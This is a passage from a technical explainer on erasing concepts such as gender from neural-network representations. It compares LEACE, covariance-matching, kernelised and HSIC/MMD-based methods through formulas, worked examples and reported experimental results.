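
ẑ = c·Σ⁻¹(x − E[X]),

e(x) = x − (c / Var(ẑ)) ẑ, where Var(ẑ) = c·Σ⁻¹c.

Here ẑ is the best linear prediction of Z from x, measured from its mean. The second line has the same form as the residualising formula, with ẑ in place of z. LEACE therefore residualises the features on a prediction of Z instead of on Z itself, so it needs no labels for new vectors.

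For the example, Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. With c = (0.5, 0),

ẑ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and Var(ẑ) = 0.25.

The amount to subtract is (0.5, 0) × 0.5(x₁ − x₂) / 0.25 = (x₁ − x₂, 0), so

e(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₂).

LEACE's mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, half that of the orthogonal projection. The projection deletes all of x₁, while LEACE deletes only the part that depends on Z and keeps the part shared with x₂.

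LEACE matches residualising here because the features predict Z perfectly. In general, the mean squared change LEACE makes is the change residualising makes divided by R², the share of Z's variance that the linear prediction explains. If the features explain a quarter of the variance, LEACE's mean squared change is four times as large.

LEACE is an oblique projection. Earlier methods were based on the assumption that an orthogonal projection must do the least damage, because it moves each point to the nearest point of the subspace it maps to. But the condition Pc = 0 fixes only the direction that P must send to zero, so LEACE is free to choose where the other points land. Belrose and colleagues prove that its choice is optimal for the ordinary squared distance and for every other distance that comes from an inner product, so users don't have to decide which features matter most before applying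 it.

On BERT vectors of the biographies, LEACE was the only method to bring logistic regression down to random accuracy with a small change to the vectors. R-LACE came close, unlike INLP. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

### Accuracy, new data and more than two classes

The guarantee covers convex losses, but not accuracy or AUROC. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used a different definition for INLP, which requires that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the largest class. Neither definition implies the other, since a linear classifier can beat that guess even when the group means are equal, and none may beat it even when the means differ.

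A classifier can also still treat men and women differently after linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the biographies and measured how differently a profession classifier recognised men and women in the same profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 for the original classifier, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. Linear guardedness allows this because it only makes the average of any linear score over all men equal to its average over all women, whereas the classifier picks the highest of 28 scores and the gap compares people within a profession.

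A second limit is the sample. As He and colleagues note, LEACE equalises the means of the data used to fit it, and the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to unseen data. A rough calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose LEACE is fitted on n examples, half from each group, with d features, where n is much larger than d. In whitened units, the estimated difference between the group means has an expected squared error of about 4/n for each feature, or 4d/n in total. LEACE removes the estimated difference, so a true difference of about the size of this error remains. If the groups are normal with the same covariance matrix, the best linear classifier for new data is then right with probability

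Φ(√(d/n)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With 768 features, this is about 61% for an eraser fitted on 10,000 examples and 53.5% for one fitted on 100,000. Reaching these scores would take a large amount of new labelled data, but someone with such data could do it using nothing more than a linear probe.

In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) fitted LEACE on a very small sample of 120 activations from language models instructed to display a trait, such as humour, or its opposite. After erasure, new linear probes tested on activations from other questions still averaged 66.3% balanced accuracy, compared with 89.3% before erasure and 50% for chance. The models' activations have far more than 120 dimensions, so the estimated direction could only be approximate.

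The remaining limit concerns the output of classifiers trained on the erased vectors. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues ask whether the predictions of a sentiment classifier, for example, could reveal gender. They prove that, under one assumption, a two-class classifier's predictions leak no more than the vectors do. The proof uses the fact that applying one linear threshold rule to the output of another gives a linear threshold rule. If the classifier's predictions helped to predict gender, some linear threshold rule on the vectors would too.

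The theorem assumes that the predictor of gender can output only two probability values, one on each side of its threshold, which in effect measures protection by accuracy. LEACE doesn't guarantee that kind of protection, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to vectors processed with LEACE. For example, the feature with standard deviations of 1 and 3 has the same mean in both groups, but a classifier that answers "yes" when the feature exceeds 1.57 does so for 6% of one group and 30% of the other.

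With more than two classes, even the stronger protection can fail. The four clusters described earlier, one in each quadrant, are a special case of a theorem in the same paper. Suppose straight boundaries divide the space into regions, and everyone within a region has the same value of Z. Then a classifier with one class per region can have linear scores and still reveal Z almost perfectly through its predictions. The leak comes from the softmax, the non-linear step that turns the scores into probabilities. The theorem shows that such leaks are possible but not how often real data are arranged this way, though a classifier with 28 professions has many more regions available than one with two classes.

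### What later layers can recover

The softmax is a single non-linear step. If someone erases Z halfway through a neural network, the vectors pass through many such steps, and each can turn non-linear dependence on Z back into a difference in means.

The most common non-linear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after a ReLU is

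E[max(0, X)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

LEACE leaves the feature with standard deviations of 1 and 3 unchanged. After a ReLU, the group means are about 0.40 and 1.20, and a linear probe can use the difference. Two ReLUs are enough to recover everything the feature contains about Z, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| and the best possible rule for predicting Z in this example is a threshold on |x|.

The same thing happens in trained networks. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE at an intermediate layer of the image model DINOv2, and linear probes could recover the erased variable within two layers.

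Belrose and colleagues respond to this problem by erasing at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE on the activations entering the first layer, erase, run the erased activations through that layer, fit a new eraser on the output, and continue to the end of the network. Each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately on the unmodified network could miss some of the information they are meant to remove.

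Repeated erasure also makes collateral damage more harmful. Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA and measured its error at predicting text in bits per byte. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than ignoring the context and predicting from word frequencies alone (2.90). Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded grammar, and that using SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance. Random directions are probably too weak a control, though, because a few of them in a space of thousands carry very little of the variation between words, while the directions that separate nouns from verbs may carry a lot.

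LEACE uses an oblique projection, which, unlike an orthogonal one, can lengthen a vector. In some models, the scrubbed activations grew from layer to layer until the computation failed. The remedy is to mix the LEACE matrix with just enough of SAL's orthogonal projection to stop the growth. The mixture keeps the guarantee because both matrices satisfy Pc = 0, so any weighted average of them does too.

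Scrubbing makes Z linearly unpredictable at the input of every layer, but the network can still use Z. Each eraser removes the difference in means that the previous layer has rebuilt, but leaves differences in spread or shape. The next layer can convert these into a difference in means and use it before the next eraser acts.

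## Is it enough to add non-linear features and then remove the variable linearly?

A linear eraser equalises the group means of its input features. If those include squares and products of the original features, it also equalises the groups' spread and correlations, which it would otherwise leave unchanged. Adding these features keeps the exact guarantees of the linear methods and extends them to more predictors, but it doesn't achieve non-linear guardedness. In a 2022 test of the idea, a small neural network trained after erasure still predicted gender with 97% accuracy.

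### Squares and products

Let φ(x) be the longer list of features. For a vector with two coordinates, it could be

φ(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²).

Every quadratic function of x is a weighted sum of these five numbers plus a constant, so the equal-means theorem applies to φ(X). If φ(X) has the same mean in every group, no quadratic predictor has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant predictor. This condition holds exactly when X has the same mean and covariance matrix in every group.

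*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) proves more generally that no polynomial of degree N predicts the group better than the best constant if the groups agree on all moments up to order N. A moment is the average of a product of features, such as E[X₁²X₂]. The paper also proves the converse for common losses such as cross-entropy. The number of moments grows quickly with N, though, and a vector of 768 numbers already has about 76 million products of three features.

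It also matters which vector the eraser changes. Suppose φ(x) = (x, x²), where x is the feature with standard deviation 1 in one group and 3 in the other. Only the average of x² differs between the groups. When LEACE is applied to this pair, it replaces x² with its overall average, 5, and leaves x unchanged because the two are uncorrelated. No weighted sum of the new pair helps to predict Z, but squaring x recovers the original x². To stop quadratic predictors, an eraser has to change x itself so that the squares of the new values have the same average in both groups.

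### Matching means and covariances

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, do this with a method called MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals". It leaves one group where it is and moves the other onto it. If group 0 is the one that moves,

e(x) = μ₁ + W(x − μ₀),

W = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2),

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the two groups' covariance matrices. The map subtracts group 0's mean, stretches or shrinks the result until its covariance matrix is Σ₁, and adds group 1's mean. Many matrices would produce the right covariance, and this one does so with the smallest mean squared change. For a single feature, W is just the ratio of the standard deviations. In the example above, MiMiC multiplies the narrow group's values by 3. Both groups are then normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so the feature is fully independent of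 Z.

That success depends on the groups being normally distributed, since a normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance. *MidSteer* (2026) describes the approach as aligning distributions under Gaussian assumptions.

MiMiC also requires knowing which group each vector belongs to. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy, and moved the vectors it classified as men's. They did not move the men's vectors that the network misclassified as women's, so the match was only approximate.

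In Singh and colleagues' tests, MiMiC still reduced unfairness more than linear erasure with LEACE did. On BERT vectors, the gap between how well a profession classifier worked for men and for women was 0.155 originally, 0.137 after LEACE and 0.093 after MiMiC. On vectors from the language model Llama 2, the corresponding gaps were 0.143, 0.133 and 0.085. Profession accuracy fell by 1.4 points for BERT and 0.3 points for Llama 2. On tweets, where the variable was dialect, matching covariances was not clearly better than matching means.

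Matching the groups' means and covariances also stops vectors from clustering by gender, at least on average. The mean squared distance between two random members of the same group is twice the group's total variance. Between members of different groups, it is the sum of the two total variances plus the squared distance between the means. These distances are equal when the means and covariances match. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance. Singh and colleagues note that the theorem concerns average distances, so smaller neighbourhoods may still differ.

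### Adding information by accident

Quirke and Belrose derive a variant called QLEACE, which gives every group the same mean and covariance, between the groups' original values. In the running example, both standard deviations become 2. They used QLEACE to erase the class labels from sets of small images, such as CIFAR-10, and then trained networks to recognise the classes from the edited images.

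This made learning harder for simple networks, as intended. On a standardised version of CIFAR-10, their learning difficulty, measured by adding up the validation loss over training sets of growing size, rose from 7.1 to 11.4. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, it fell from 5.1 to 1.7. In the main experiments, the more advanced networks did badly for about 16 passes through the data, then reached a lower loss than they did on unedited images.

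Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". They say it happens because pixel values lie in a fixed range, and a separate map for each class gives each class its own range. Suppose every pixel lies between 0 and 1 with mean 0.5. If the eraser stretches one class by a factor of 1.2 and shrinks another by 0.8, their ranges become −0.1 to 1.1 and 0.1 to 0.9, so any value outside the narrower range must come from the first class. Residualising a yes-or-no feature creates the same problem. MiMiC avoids it when a network predicts the group from x, because the whole procedure is then a function of x alone.

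### Deleting the directions where the spread differs most

CovMatch, the covariance step in Avitan and colleagues' strongest method, avoids backfiring by treating every vector alike. It computes the difference between the groups' covariance matrices, ΔΣ = Σ₁ − Σ₀. For a direction v of length one, v·ΔΣv is the difference between the groups' variances along v. The eigenvectors of ΔΣ with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, are therefore the directions in which the spreads differ most. CovMatch deletes the top two:

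e(x) = x − (v₁·x)v₁ − (v₂·x)v₂.

Avitan and colleagues argue that the remaining eigenvectors describe noise. They report that deleting three or more did not reduce leakage further and began to damage other attributes. They leave out higher moments because about 7,000 examples are too few to estimate them reliably.

Deleting two directions was enough on their data, but this isn't guaranteed in general. For example, if 768 independent normal features each have a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 1.1 in the other, all the eigenvalues of ΔΣ are equal, so CovMatch deletes two arbitrary directions and leaves 766. A probe that sums the squares of the 766 remaining coordinates would identify the group correctly about 97% of the time. On real activations, LEACE followed by CovMatch left gender 14.8 points above the floor on average, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the remaining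 information was in the covariances or in higher moments.

Quirke and Belrose applied a similar projection to their images in addition to LEACE. In most cases, the networks unexpectedly learned more easily than after LEACE alone. They suspect that deleting high-variance directions acts like data augmentation, a standard way of improving training by varying the inputs, but a check with standardised pixels was ambiguous. They advise caution with every quadratic eraser they tested.

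### No finite number of moments is enough

*Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* (2022) compares these conditions to electrostatics. A difference in means resembles a dipole, the simplest imbalance between positive and negative charge, and a difference in covariances resembles a quadrupole, the next simplest. The comparison suggests a series of improving approximations, in which an eraser matches means, then covariances, then third moments.

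An eraser that stops anywhere in the series can miss everything. Suppose a feature takes these values:

| | Values and probabilities | E[X] | E[X²] | E[X³] | E[X⁴] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | −1 or 1, with ½ each | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second group | −2, 0 or 2, with ⅛, ¾ and ⅛ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The first three moments agree, so LEACE, MiMiC and CovMatch would all leave this feature unchanged. But the groups share no values, so x determines Z. The degree-four polynomial x²(4 − x²)/3 recovers Z without error, since it equals 1 for everyone in the first group and 0 for everyone in the second. Even a quadratic rule can beat chance in accuracy, because the guarantee covers only convex losses. If the groups are equally large, guessing "second group" whenever x² is below ½ is right 87.5% of the time.

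Matching the fourth moment as well would not solve the problem. The probabilities in the table come from the row 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 of Pascal's triangle, with entries assigned alternately to the second group and the first. A longer row gives two groups that match on more moments but still have no values in common. Simai and colleagues also note that maps built on such population statistics don't guarantee non-linear guardedness.

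### What a kernel does

If the data are bounded, two groups that agree on every moment have the same distribution. Matching every moment would take infinitely many features, which no computer can store. But many linear methods need only the inner products between examples, which a kernel gives directly.

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that equals φ(x)·φ(x′) for some list of features φ. For single numbers, take k(x, x′) = (1 + xx′)². Multiplying out gives

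1 + 2xx′ + x²x′² = φ(x)·φ(x′), with φ(x) = (1, √2x, x²).

Computing the left-hand side takes one multiplication, one addition and one squaring, and doesn't require computing φ. For vectors of 768 numbers, replacing xx′ with x·x′ in the same formula gives the inner product of two lists of 296,065 features.

The Gaussian kernel measures similarity as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. It has infinitely many features. When x is a single number, these are all the powers of x, each multiplied by exp(−γx²) and a constant that shrinks rapidly for high powers.

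A linear classifier trained in the feature space has weights of the form w = α₁φ(x₁) + … + αₙφ(xₙ), a combination of the training examples. Its score for a new example is

w·φ(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x),

which is a weighted sum of the example's similarities to the training data. As a function of x, this score can be highly non-linear. An eraser can delete the direction w from the feature space in the same way, since the deletion also involves only inner products.

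### Two kernelised erasers

Shao and colleagues extend SAL to kernels as kSAL. It builds two n × n matrices, one with the kernel's value for every pair of training examples and one with the inner products of their labels. The top k eigenvectors of the product of these matrices give the k feature-space directions that covary most with Z, and kSAL removes those directions.

On GloVe word vectors, classifiers with a linear, a quadratic and a Gaussian kernel predicted gender with 100%, 99.9% and 95.7% accuracy. After kSAL deleted two directions, their accuracy fell to 50.2%, 44.5% and 50.2%. Deleting only one direction had no effect on the linear and quadratic classifiers, which is surprising for a binary variable. This is probably because the algorithm, as written, doesn't centre the kernel's features, so each group's mean contributes a separate direction.

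These scores show protection against a classifier that uses the same kernel as the eraser. On the biographies, with the quadratic kernel, the gap between men and women fell from 0.33 to 0.25 and profession accuracy stayed at 77%. With the Gaussian kernel, accuracy rose from 61% to 68%, but the gap also grew, from 0.23 to 0.31. Shao and colleagues saw heavy overfitting with the Gaussian kernel and suggest that deleting directions reduced the overfitting.

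In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) start from R-LACE, the game between a predictor and a projection. With exact kernels, its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, so it can't be used on more than a few hundred. They therefore represent each example by 1,024 numbers whose inner products approximate the kernel, and run R-LACE on those.

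### Getting back to an ordinary vector

Both methods produce vectors outside the original representation space. The output of kSAL has n − k coordinates, almost 15,000 for the biographies, so a later layer of a network that takes 768 can't use it. Mapping the output back requires finding a vector y in the original space whose features φ(y) match the features left after erasure. This is called the pre-image problem, and it usually has no exact solution.

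In the example with standard deviations 1 and 3, the group means of the quadratic kernel's features, φ(x) = (1, √2x, x²), differ only in the third coordinate. The projection sets that coordinate to zero and leaves (1, √2x, 0). A number y with these features would have to satisfy both y = x and y² = 0, so no such number exists unless x is zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues settle for a compromise. They train a neural network to produce a y that keeps two quantities small: the squared distance between φ(y) and the erased features, and the squared length of whatever φ(y) still has in the deleted direction. In the example, these add up to

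2(x − y)² + 2y⁴,

which is smallest when y + 2y³ = x. This turns 3 into 1 and 18 into 2. It shrinks large values but keeps their order, so |y| exceeds 0.745 exactly when |x| exceeds 1.57. The rule that predicted Z with 74% accuracy before erasure works just as well afterwards. Even the kernel used for erasure can exploit the difference, because y² is still larger on average in the wider group.

### The 2022 experiment

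Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether any single kernel has a feature space containing everything a predictor could use to recover gender. They took the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased GloVe words and divided them into 7,350 for training, 3,150 for development and 4,500 for testing. They erased gender with seven kernels, including two mixtures, and tried several settings for most of them, with four runs each. Before erasure, every kernel's classifier was more than 99% accurate.

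Inside the feature space, erasure worked. A new linear classifier reached 50.59%, and always guessing the larger class would have scored 50.58%. The vectors that came back from the feature space gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial classifier, fixed settings | Gaussian classifier, fixed settings | Small neural network |
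|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 93 | 97 |
| Learned mixture | 69 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Equal mixture | 49 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

Erasure protected well against predictors using the same kernel in some cases and partially in others, but the protection didn't transfer to other predictors. Erasing with a polynomial kernel failed even against a polynomial kernel with different settings, and a network with one hidden layer recovered gender 97% of the time regardless of the eraser. Against the three predictors on the right, the non-linear erasers did no better than the linear one, except that the Gaussian classifier scored 93% instead of 96% after erasure with the sigmoid kernel. The 49% score when the sigmoid kernel was used for both erasure and prediction means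 little, because the settings used for erasure make that kernel almost linear on vectors of length one.

The vectors remained useful after erasure. The correlation between their similarity and human ratings of word similarity fell only slightly, from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On the biographies, erasure with a Gaussian kernel lowered profession accuracy from 76.9% to 74.2%. These small losses are less impressive because the word vectors also kept some of their information about gender.

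### Why the protection did not transfer

The results fit Akbari and colleagues' argument that linear removal in a feature space leaves non-linear patterns there, just as x still revealed Z after LEACE had replaced x² with a constant. Deleting one of infinitely many directions usually leaves enough information to identify x, and therefore everything x reveals about Z.

Linear removal does bring the features φ(X) close to independence from the removed variable if the features are close to normally distributed, an exception that Akbari and colleagues name. This condition is hard to meet because the features are functions of one another. For example, the points (x, x²) all lie on a parabola, whereas normally distributed points would fill an ellipse.

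Mapping back to ordinary vectors probably did further damage. In the quadratic kernels that Ravfogel and colleagues tried, squares and products make up only 0.2% to 2.5% of the squared length of φ(x) for vectors of length one, and the constant and linear terms make up the rest. The trained map back had an average error of 1.8% across all the kernels, measured in the same way, so it could have missed the quadratic features entirely. That would explain why a polynomial eraser did no better than a linear one.

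With a suitable kernel, equal means in feature space guarantee independence, but the means must be those of φ(y), where y is the vector that users receive. The kernelised erasers equalise the means of the projected features, which aren't the features of any released vector. Akbari and colleagues point out that the stricter condition has no closed-form solution, so an eraser has to approach it through training that reduces a measure of dependence such as HSIC.

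### Where these methods are still useful

Kernelised erasure suits cases where the erased data will only feed a classifier with one known, fixed kernel. The user can then pass the projected kernel values to the classifier without converting back to ordinary vectors. The equal-means guarantee covers that classifier, up to sampling error and, as usual, only for convex losses.

Matching means and covariances takes little compute, and it is also useful when narrowing the gap between groups helps even if some information survives. It can also move a model towards one value of a variable, which is called steering. Singh and colleagues used MiMiC to shift the activations of the language model GPT-2 towards those of non-toxic text as it wrote. The share of toxic continuations fell from 25% to 9%, compared with 16% when they matched only the means, although the text became somewhat less fluent. Erasure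 would be unsuitable here, because a model that can't tell toxic text from harmless text may produce more toxic text.

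## How do methods that aim at full independence work?

Methods that aim at full independence train the map e itself, so they don't have to convert erased kernel features back into an ordinary vector. During training, most of them measure how strongly the output V = e(X) still depends on Z, and adjust e to reduce that dependence. The usual measures are MMD and HSIC. With a suitable kernel, each is zero only if V and Z are independent, but training only reaches a small value, which is estimated from a sample.

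### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between two groups' means in a kernel's feature space. Let x and x′ be random members of one group, and y and y′ random members of the other. Multiplying out the squared distance leaves only inner products, which the kernel k supplies:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

This is the average similarity within each group minus twice the average similarity between the groups. For samples of n₀ and n₁ examples, the simplest estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

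(1/n₀²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n₁²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/n₀n₁) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums include comparisons of each example with itself, so the estimate is usually positive even if the groups have the same distribution. Saillenfest and Lemberger use an unbiased version that leaves out these comparisons and divides by n₀(n₀ − 1) and n₁(n₁ − 1) instead.

The kernel determines which differences between the groups MMD can detect. With k(x, x′) = x·x′, MMD is the distance between the groups' ordinary means, so it is zero when those means are equal, which is the condition that LEACE satisfies. A kernel is characteristic if two different distributions never have the same mean in its feature space. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only if the groups have the same distribution. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), is characteristic for every positive bandwidth σ.

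### A calculation with four numbers

Suppose one group has the values −1 and 1, and the other has −3 and 3. Both means are zero, so a linear eraser would leave the feature alone. With σ = 2, the Gaussian kernel gives these similarities:

| Distance between two values | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 0.135 |
| 6 | 0.011 |

The average similarity is (1 + 0.607)/2 = 0.803 within the first group and (1 + 0.011)/2 = 0.506 within the second. Between the groups it is (0.607 + 0.135)/2 = 0.371. The simple estimate is therefore

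MMD² = 0.803 + 0.506 − 2 × 0.371 = 0.567.

A permutation test can check whether such an estimate could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the estimate each time. Here the four values can be split into pairs in only three ways, which give 0.220, 0.567 and 1.162. The real labels give 0.567, the middle result, so these four values are no evidence of a difference. The unbiased estimate is −0.12. A squared distance can't be negative, so this also reflects the tiny sample. If each value occurred 25 times, the unbiased estimate would be 0.55, and shuffled labels would rarely give more than 0.1.

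### What bandwidth and sample size change

With σ = 20, the simple estimate for the same four numbers falls from 0.567 to 0.0003. At this bandwidth, the similarity is almost exactly 1 − (x − x′)²/2σ², so the estimate depends almost entirely on the difference between the means. With σ = 0.2, each value is similar only to itself, and all three splits give an estimate of 1. So a characteristic kernel can still miss a real difference if its bandwidth is far too large or too small for the data.

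The common remedy is to set σ to a typical distance between examples, such as the median. Saillenfest and Lemberger add up five Gaussian kernels with bandwidths from one eighth to twice the typical distance, but found that a single kernel gave similar results. Akbari and colleagues found that narrower kernels erased more aggressively, and suggest that such kernels can pick up accidental patterns in the sample.

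A permutation test can miss a weak dependence if the sample is small. Simai and colleagues tested whether the codes their method produced from tweets were independent of dialect, using 20 separate samples at each of three sizes. The tests rejected independence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of those of 2,000 and 13 of those of 5,000. If the codes had been independent of dialect, about one test in 20 would have rejected independence at each size.

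### HSIC

MMD compares groups, so it doesn't apply directly to a continuous variable such as age. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, uses a second kernel for Z. It adds up the squared covariances between every feature of V and every feature of Z, where the two kernels define the features. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n².

K is the n × n matrix of similarities between the vectors, L is the corresponding matrix for Z, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the averages. The result is large when pairs that are similar in V also tend to be similar in Z. Some papers, such as *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), divide by (n − 1)² instead. For the four numbers above, with a kernel that is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, the two versions give 0.071 and 0.126. The difference vanishes in large samples.

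*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that HSIC equals the squared MMD between the real distribution of pairs (V, Z) and the distribution in which V and Z are drawn independently. If the kernel on the pairs is characteristic, HSIC is therefore zero only when V and Z are independent.

For a binary Z with a share p of ones and the equal-label kernel, the relationship is even simpler:

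HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD².

In the example, 2 × (1/16) × 0.567 = 0.071. So when Z is binary, methods that minimise HSIC and methods that minimise MMD have the same goal, and differ mainly in the maps they train and how they preserve other information.

An eraser can also lower HSIC without removing any information. If every vector is multiplied by 0.001, a kernel with a fixed bandwidth gives nearly the same value for every pair, so HSIC falls almost to zero, but multiplying by 1,000 undoes the change. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. therefore normalise the vectors before measuring dependence.

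The n × n matrices also take a lot of memory and time to compute. Simai and colleagues train on batches of 16,384 examples, for which one matrix has about 270 million entries. Both groups avoid these matrices by using random Fourier features, a finite list of randomly chosen waves whose inner products approximate the Gaussian kernel. No finite list of features is characteristic for continuous vectors, so the guarantee that zero means independence becomes approximate. Simai and colleagues found that the approximation did not measurably worsen their results, and that the exact calculation was eight times slower at that batch size.

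### LEOPARD: a projection that matches the groups

LEOPARD writes its orthogonal projection as P = BBᵀ, where B is a matrix with r perpendicular columns of length one, one for each direction to keep. It minimises

γ‖BᵀB − I‖² + MMD²(P × group 0, P × group 1).

The first term keeps the columns of B close to perpendicular and of length one. The second is the discrepancy between the projected groups, and if Z has more than two categories, it becomes a sum over all pairs of groups. The algorithm has three steps:

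1. Choose r and start with a B that keeps the first r coordinates.
2. Update B by gradient descent for a fixed number of passes through the data.
3. Replace BBᵀ with the nearest exact projection, which the eigenvectors of BBᵀ give.

The last step can bring back some dependence on Z, because training optimised the approximate projection. The final value of ‖BᵀB − I‖² equals the squared distance between the matrices before and after this step, so users can check how much the projection changed.

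A longer version of the method first applies LEACE, in a form that makes it an orthogonal projection, and then runs LEOPARD on the remaining dimensions. The LEACE step is useful because a small MMD doesn't guarantee equal means, although an MMD of exactly zero does. Suppose 768 independent normal features have standard deviation 1 in two equally large groups, and the group means are 2 apart along one direction. A linear classifier can then be right 84% of the time. Yet with σ set to the typical distance between examples, about 39, MMD² is only about 0.0016 on a scale from 0 to 2. Most of the distance between two examples comes from the other 767 directions, so removing the one that separates the groups barely lowers the loss. LEACE removes it exactly, at least on the data used for fitting.

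Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend large batches for removing gender because larger batches make the MMD estimate more accurate. But when they removed gender from word vectors without the LEACE stage, batches of 2,048 words left slightly less gender information than training on all 10,777 words at once, for every r from 100 to 275. This may be because smaller batches allow more updates per pass through the data.

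LEOPARD assumes that some subspace contains all the information about Z. If none does, the projection has to discard too much. In the earlier example of 768 independent normal features with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, every direction has a different spread in the two groups, so the only projection that makes the groups' distributions identical discards everything. If both groups have mean zero, a non-linear map could divide each vector by its length, which would make the result independent of Z while preserving every vector's direction.

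### Obliviator: an encoder and a realignment step

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small neural networks. Each takes the current vectors Xᵢ, starting with X itself, and produces new vectors V that minimise

HSIC(V, Z) − a HSIC(V, Xᵢ) − b HSIC(V, X) − c HSIC(V, Y).

Y is a task label, such as profession, and users without one leave out the last term. The first term removes dependence on Z, and the others help keep V dependent on the information worth keeping. HSIC adds many separate patterns of dependence into one number, so an encoder may lose a weak but useful pattern. Akbari and colleagues therefore keep the terms for X and Xᵢ even when Y is available, because a pattern that is weak relative to Y may be stronger relative to X.

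After training each encoder, Obliviator realigns the features by solving an eigenvalue problem:

1. Compute the kernel features of V, using an approximation.
2. Keep only the directions in this feature space that have zero covariance with Z.
3. Among these, find the directions that covary most with Xᵢ, X and, if available, Y.
4. Use each vector's coordinates along these directions as the input to the next encoder, and discard directions whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold.

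The second step resembles kSAL, but here it is only meant to avoid reintroducing Z while the third step makes useful information more prominent. The next encoder then works on the remaining dependence. These steps repeat until newly trained probes score close to the floor.

Repeated realignment can leave vectors with very few dimensions. In one experiment on biographies, Akbari and colleagues first fine-tuned a BERT model to predict profession. At an intermediate stage, each biography's vector had only three dimensions. That may be enough to separate professors from physicians, but probably not for every later use.

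Simai and colleagues object to using HSIC to preserve information because HSIC(V, X) depends on the kernel and on the scale of V, whereas the amount of information in V doesn't. They prove that two codes can have the same HSIC with X but different mutual information with it. Obliviator's normalisation rules out the simplest case, rescaling, but maximising HSIC can still favour patterns that suit the kernel over those that carry the most information. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee an optimal result because their training problem isn't convex.

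### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues preserve information by reconstruction instead. An encoder e turns the vector x into a code v = e(x), and a decoder d receives both the code and the value of Z and tries to rebuild x. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ HSIC(V, Z).

Since the decoder receives Z separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The reconstruction error encourages the code to keep everything else in x, and the HSIC term penalises any dependence on Z. The code has 512 numbers, and both networks are small. Training updates the encoder and decoder together, without an adversary or alternating steps. Users can also change Z when decoding. For example, encoding a woman's biography and decoding it with the label "man" estimates the corresponding vector for a man.

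### Why reconstruction and independence are sufficient

Simai and colleagues define perfect non-linear guardedness more strictly than usual. The code V must be independent of Z, and no other code computed from X and independent of Z may contain more information about X. They prove that V satisfies this definition if it is independent of Z and the decoder reconstructs X exactly.

The proof uses entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a variable is, and assumes that all the variables are discrete. Since V is computed from X alone, also knowing Z adds nothing to what X reveals about V:

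I(X; V) = I(X, Z; V) = I(Z; V) + I(X; V | Z).

Independence makes I(Z; V) zero. The remaining term is, by definition,

I(X; V | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | V, Z).

The last entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains given the code and Z. It is zero when the code and Z together determine X exactly, so I(X; V) = H(X | Z). Entropy can't be negative, so no code independent of Z can carry more information about X.

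The theorem assumes that Z has been removed, because independence is one of its two conditions. It shows that exact reconstruction rules out any unnecessary loss of information. This is useful because the constant eraser, which discards all information, also produces an independent code.

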